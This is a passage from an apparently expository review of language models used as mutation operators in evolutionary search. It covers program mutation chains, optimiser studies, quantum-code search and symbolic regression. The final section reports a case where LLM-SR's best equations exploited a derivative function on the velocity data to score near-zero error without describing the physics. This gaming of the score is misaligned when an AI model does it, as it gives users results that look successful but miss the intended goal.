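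Brandenberger and colleagues present this as a difference between blind averaging and guided improvement. But ordinary Gaussian mutation has μ = 1, so it already belongs to the linear case, as does averaging two parents and adding noise. A μ above 1 doesn't require knowledge of the objective either. If the score were −x, the same operator would work just as well from a negative starting point, because it amplifies whatever lead the parent has. The theorem is more useful as a warning about operators that partly undo the gains from selection. For example, a language model that keeps moving programs back toward its usual style could behave like a mutation with μ below 1.

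A second theorem concerns variety, in a task where the search must learn a hidden string of n bits from equations about it. Generation produces a random equation, and recombination adds two stored ones. If the search can store only w equations at a time, the best possible strategy in the model needs on the order of w + 2^(n−w) queries. With 20 bits, that is roughly 20 queries if it can store 20 equations, but about 1,000 if it can store 10. Real systems often keep only dozens or low hundreds of candidates to limit language-model calls, though their problems may not have this structure.

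### Mutation chains without selection

Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, studied where a language model's mutations lead without selection. They gave a model a short program for steering an agent around a grid, asked for a mutated version, and fed the result back in for 300 steps, accepting every valid mutation. The prompt listed the allowed commands but contained no task or score, so the operator was blind to any objective.

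Their main experiment used 50 wordings of the instruction and three starting programs, which gave 150 chains with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a small model. They counted how many different programs and skeletons each chain visited. A skeleton keeps a program's control structure but ignores details such as whether the agent turns left or right.

The baseline replaced random subtrees of the same programs with new random ones. Its chains visited about 270 programs and 143 skeletons on average. The median language-model chain visited about 10 skeletons. Of these chains, 71% visited fewer than 100 programs, and many ended up alternating between the same two.

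This kind of convergence requires only that some forms are easier to enter than to leave. A random walk similarly spends most of its time in states where it moves little.

The wording mattered a great deal. Gurkan and colleagues ran 30 further chains with each of four instructions.

| Instruction | Mean programs visited | Mean skeletons visited |
|---|---|---|
| Include exploratory modifications | 269 | 140 |
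| Make minor but meaningful modifications | 52 | 6 |
| Slightly restructure the program | 44 | 16 |
| Apply a small mutation | 52 | 1.7 |

Part of the difference in skeletons may come from the instruction to make small changes. A model asked for a small change will usually swap one detail and leave the structure alone, while the random baseline could replace most of a program at once. But small changes would still add up to many different programs if the model sampled them evenly, so the repeated visits to about 50 programs suggest a preference.

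Models also differed in how varied their programs were. Over 300 steps, Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as 6 different programs, all with the same skeleton, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning turned on produced up to 301 programs with 225 skeletons. Reasoning increased variety in both models tested with and without it. These comparisons used one chain per prompt and model, and all the experiments used one small artificial language. Gurkan and colleagues suspect that the models favour forms common in their training data, but the chains show only that the models favour certain forms, not why.

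### What makes a model a good optimiser

A narrow operator can be an advantage when there is selection. In *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the same evolutionary loop with 15 language models on eight tasks, including route planning, prompt writing, equation discovery and bin packing. Each run had 30 generations of 10 offspring and drew its parents from the top fifth of the population.

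Models that did better on their first attempt at a task usually also finished higher, but models with nearly equal first attempts often had very different final results. The share of valid offspring that beat their parents predicted the final result, while the novelty of a model's proposals, measured as the distance from the nearest earlier solution, did not. Adding this share to a regression that already included first-attempt ability and the size of the changes raised the explained variance from 20% to 37%. Larger changes went with worse results, but only because they improved on the parent less often.

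Within a generation, more novel proposals were associated with more new best scores as long as the population stayed concentrated in one region. Novelty helped much less in runs whose candidates were widely scattered.

These correlations follow partly from how the measures are defined, since a run that often improves on its parents will tend to finish with a high score. Zhang and colleagues ran a more direct test in which a second model wrote a share of the offspring. This model had similar first-attempt ability but a lower hit rate. On route planning and bin packing, results fell steadily as its share grew. In prompt writing, the effect was weaker and less consistent. They acknowledge that swapping models changes more than the hit rate. Most of the models were also from the generation of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5.

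### Quantum codes

Comparisons with blind search show more directly what the learned operator contributes. In the search for quantum codes, n is the number of physical qubits and k is the number of logical qubits they encode. The distance d is the smallest number of qubit errors that can corrupt the encoded information without being detected. A code with distance 2 can detect a single error but can't correct it.

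Cruz-Benito and colleagues compared search methods by adding up the largest k that each found on eight grid sizes. One genetic algorithm mutated the exponents of individual codes. Another mutated generator programs, as the language model did, but with blind edits such as changing a number or duplicating a block.

| Search | Reported budget (codes) | Total k |
|---|---|---|
| Random codes | 8,000 | 172 |
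| Random codes | 80,000 | 299 |
| Genetic algorithm on exponents | 80,000 | 703 |
| Genetic algorithm on programs | 14,000 | 1,037 |
| Language model, first campaign | 213,216 | 704 |
| Language model, second campaign | 15,690 | 464 |
| Language model, third campaign | 49,699 | 704 |

The blind genetic algorithm on programs scored 47% higher than the best language-model campaigns with a much smaller budget, and more than twice as high as the campaign with a similar one. The budgets aren't matched, though, and Cruz-Benito and colleagues warn against reading too much into the comparison.

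But all of its codes had distance 2 or less, so they could not correct errors. The genetic algorithm on exponents reached a figure of merit, kd²/n, of at most 4.0 in codes with a verified distance of 4 to 6. The language model's programs reached 12.0 with a code that turned out to be two copies of a known code side by side, and 8.0 with one that doesn't split in this way.

The language model's search received estimates of distance, while the genetic algorithm on programs received none. The language model also started from about 300 lines of handwritten code that already contained the pattern behind the only family in the first three campaigns to reach a distance of 6 or more. Because of these differences, the comparison does not show that the language model understood the intended goal better.

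The model's own largest improvement was guided by a faulty score. After the best-scoring code turned out to keep the two polynomial variables separate, the model rewrote the program around that pattern, and the score rose by 40%. But the distance estimates used at the time were up to 12 times too high, and every code of this type in the catalogue has distance 2 or 4.

### Equations and other scientific problems

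The case for language models is stronger in symbolic regression, the search for an equation that fits a set of measurements. In *EvoMO-SR*, Rossetti, Bäck and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, propose the form of each equation, and a separate optimiser fit its constants. They tested EvoMO-SR on 129 problems made by adding artificial terms to known scientific formulas. EvoMO-SR and LLM-SR, an earlier language-model system, generated 1,000 equations each. PySR, Operon and GP-GOMEA, which use genetic programming, had 1,000 evaluations each.

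The table gives the equations' error relative to always predicting the average, so a value of 1 is no better than predicting the average. The "new range" columns give the error on data outside the range of the training data.

| Method | Physics | Physics, new range | Chemistry | Chemistry, new range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PySR | 0.323 | 0.230 | 0.263 | 181 |
| Operon | 0.158 | 0.151 | 0.0104 | 7.54 |
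| GP-GOMEA | 0.0411 | 0.0405 | 0.00197 | 2.59 |
| LLM-SR | 0.000041 | 0.00077 | 0.000011 | 0.334 |
| EvoMO-SR | 0.000059 | 0.000055 | 0.0000023 | 0.0063 |

A budget of 1,000 is very small for genetic programming, which normally relies on very large numbers of trials that each take little compute. The language models also had information the other methods lacked, because the prompt explained what the variables meant, for example that the data came from a damped oscillator with a driving force. Since the equations were altered versions of known formulas, that description narrowed the search considerably.

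In a better-controlled test, Rossetti and colleagues kept EvoMO-SR's loop and changed only the mutations, replacing the language model's with random subtree changes. On two oscillator problems, with five runs each, the language model gave lower errors than either the random changes or a mixture of the two. The test isolates the operator's effect but doesn't explain it, because the description of the physics contributed to the operator's success.

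None of the methods recovered the structure of the true equations well, even when their own equations had low error. On the physics problems, GP-GOMEA's equations shared the most substructure with the true ones by one of the two measures used.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery*, Song, Lu and colleagues (2025) used several language models in search loops for eight research projects. Protein design and symbolic regression were among the projects with the clearest gains. In another project, three of the models found the most polarisable of 1.37 million metal complexes within 100 proposals, whereas 100 random guesses would have had about a 1 in 14,000 chance of finding it. Yet no model did well on test questions about the properties of such complexes.

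Most of the language models failed to beat an evolutionary algorithm on the Ising model, a physics problem of finding the best arrangement of many interacting spins. They also did worse than conventional software at planning chemical syntheses, often because their routes contained invalid molecules or reactions.

### Hit rate against variety

Suppose a directed operator improves the parent with 20% of its proposals and a blind one with 1%. The directed operator finds improvements 20 times as fast until the search needs a change that it rarely proposes. If it proposes that change once in a million attempts and the blind operator does so once in 10,000, the blind operator will find it 100 times sooner on average. Giving the blind operator a tenth of the attempts would cut the average wait from a million attempts to about 92,000, but the search would lose roughly a tenth of its ordinary improvements.

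In the short runs described above, a lack of variety doesn't seem to have been the main limit. Novelty didn't predict success over 300 offspring, and mixing in random mutations didn't help EvoMO-SR over 1,000. Variety may matter more in longer searches. In the third quantum-code campaign, roughly the last 275 of 500 iterations brought only one improvement, of 1.2%. The second campaign added no codes to those found by the first, but the third, which kept ten times as many programs as the second and ran twice as long, added 145.

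As long as the search rejects offspring that score worse than their parents, the model's biases can't lower the best score, but they can prevent the model from ever generating the offspring that would raise it.

### Toward the objective or toward the training data

A model's proposals can be biased toward the objective, toward the model's habits, or toward both. Suppose a model mutates a slow, wordy program. When the task is to make the program faster, 60% of proposals replace a block with a standard library function, 30% store results for reuse and 10% shorten the code. When the task is to make it shorter, the figures are 60%, 10% and 30%. The 20-point shift from storing results to shortening the code is a response to the objective. The unchanged 60% is a habit, and it helps with both tasks if the library function is faster and shorter than the block it replaces.

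Measuring a model's habit separately from its response to the objective would require running the same model on the same parent with several different objectives. Gurkan and colleagues measured habit alone, because their prompts contained no objective. Zhang and colleagues' hit rates combine the two, since a habit that suits the task raises the hit rate as much as a real response does.

In one case from the oscillator problems, both biases favoured the score over the intended goal. The task was to find a formula for acceleration from data that included velocity. In 7 of 40 runs, LLM-SR's best answer used a standard Python function that computes the rate of change of a list of numbers. Acceleration is the rate of change of velocity, so the error was close to zero, but the answer didn't describe the forces on the oscillator. A mutation operator limited to arithmetic and ordinary mathematical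 functions couldn't have produced it.
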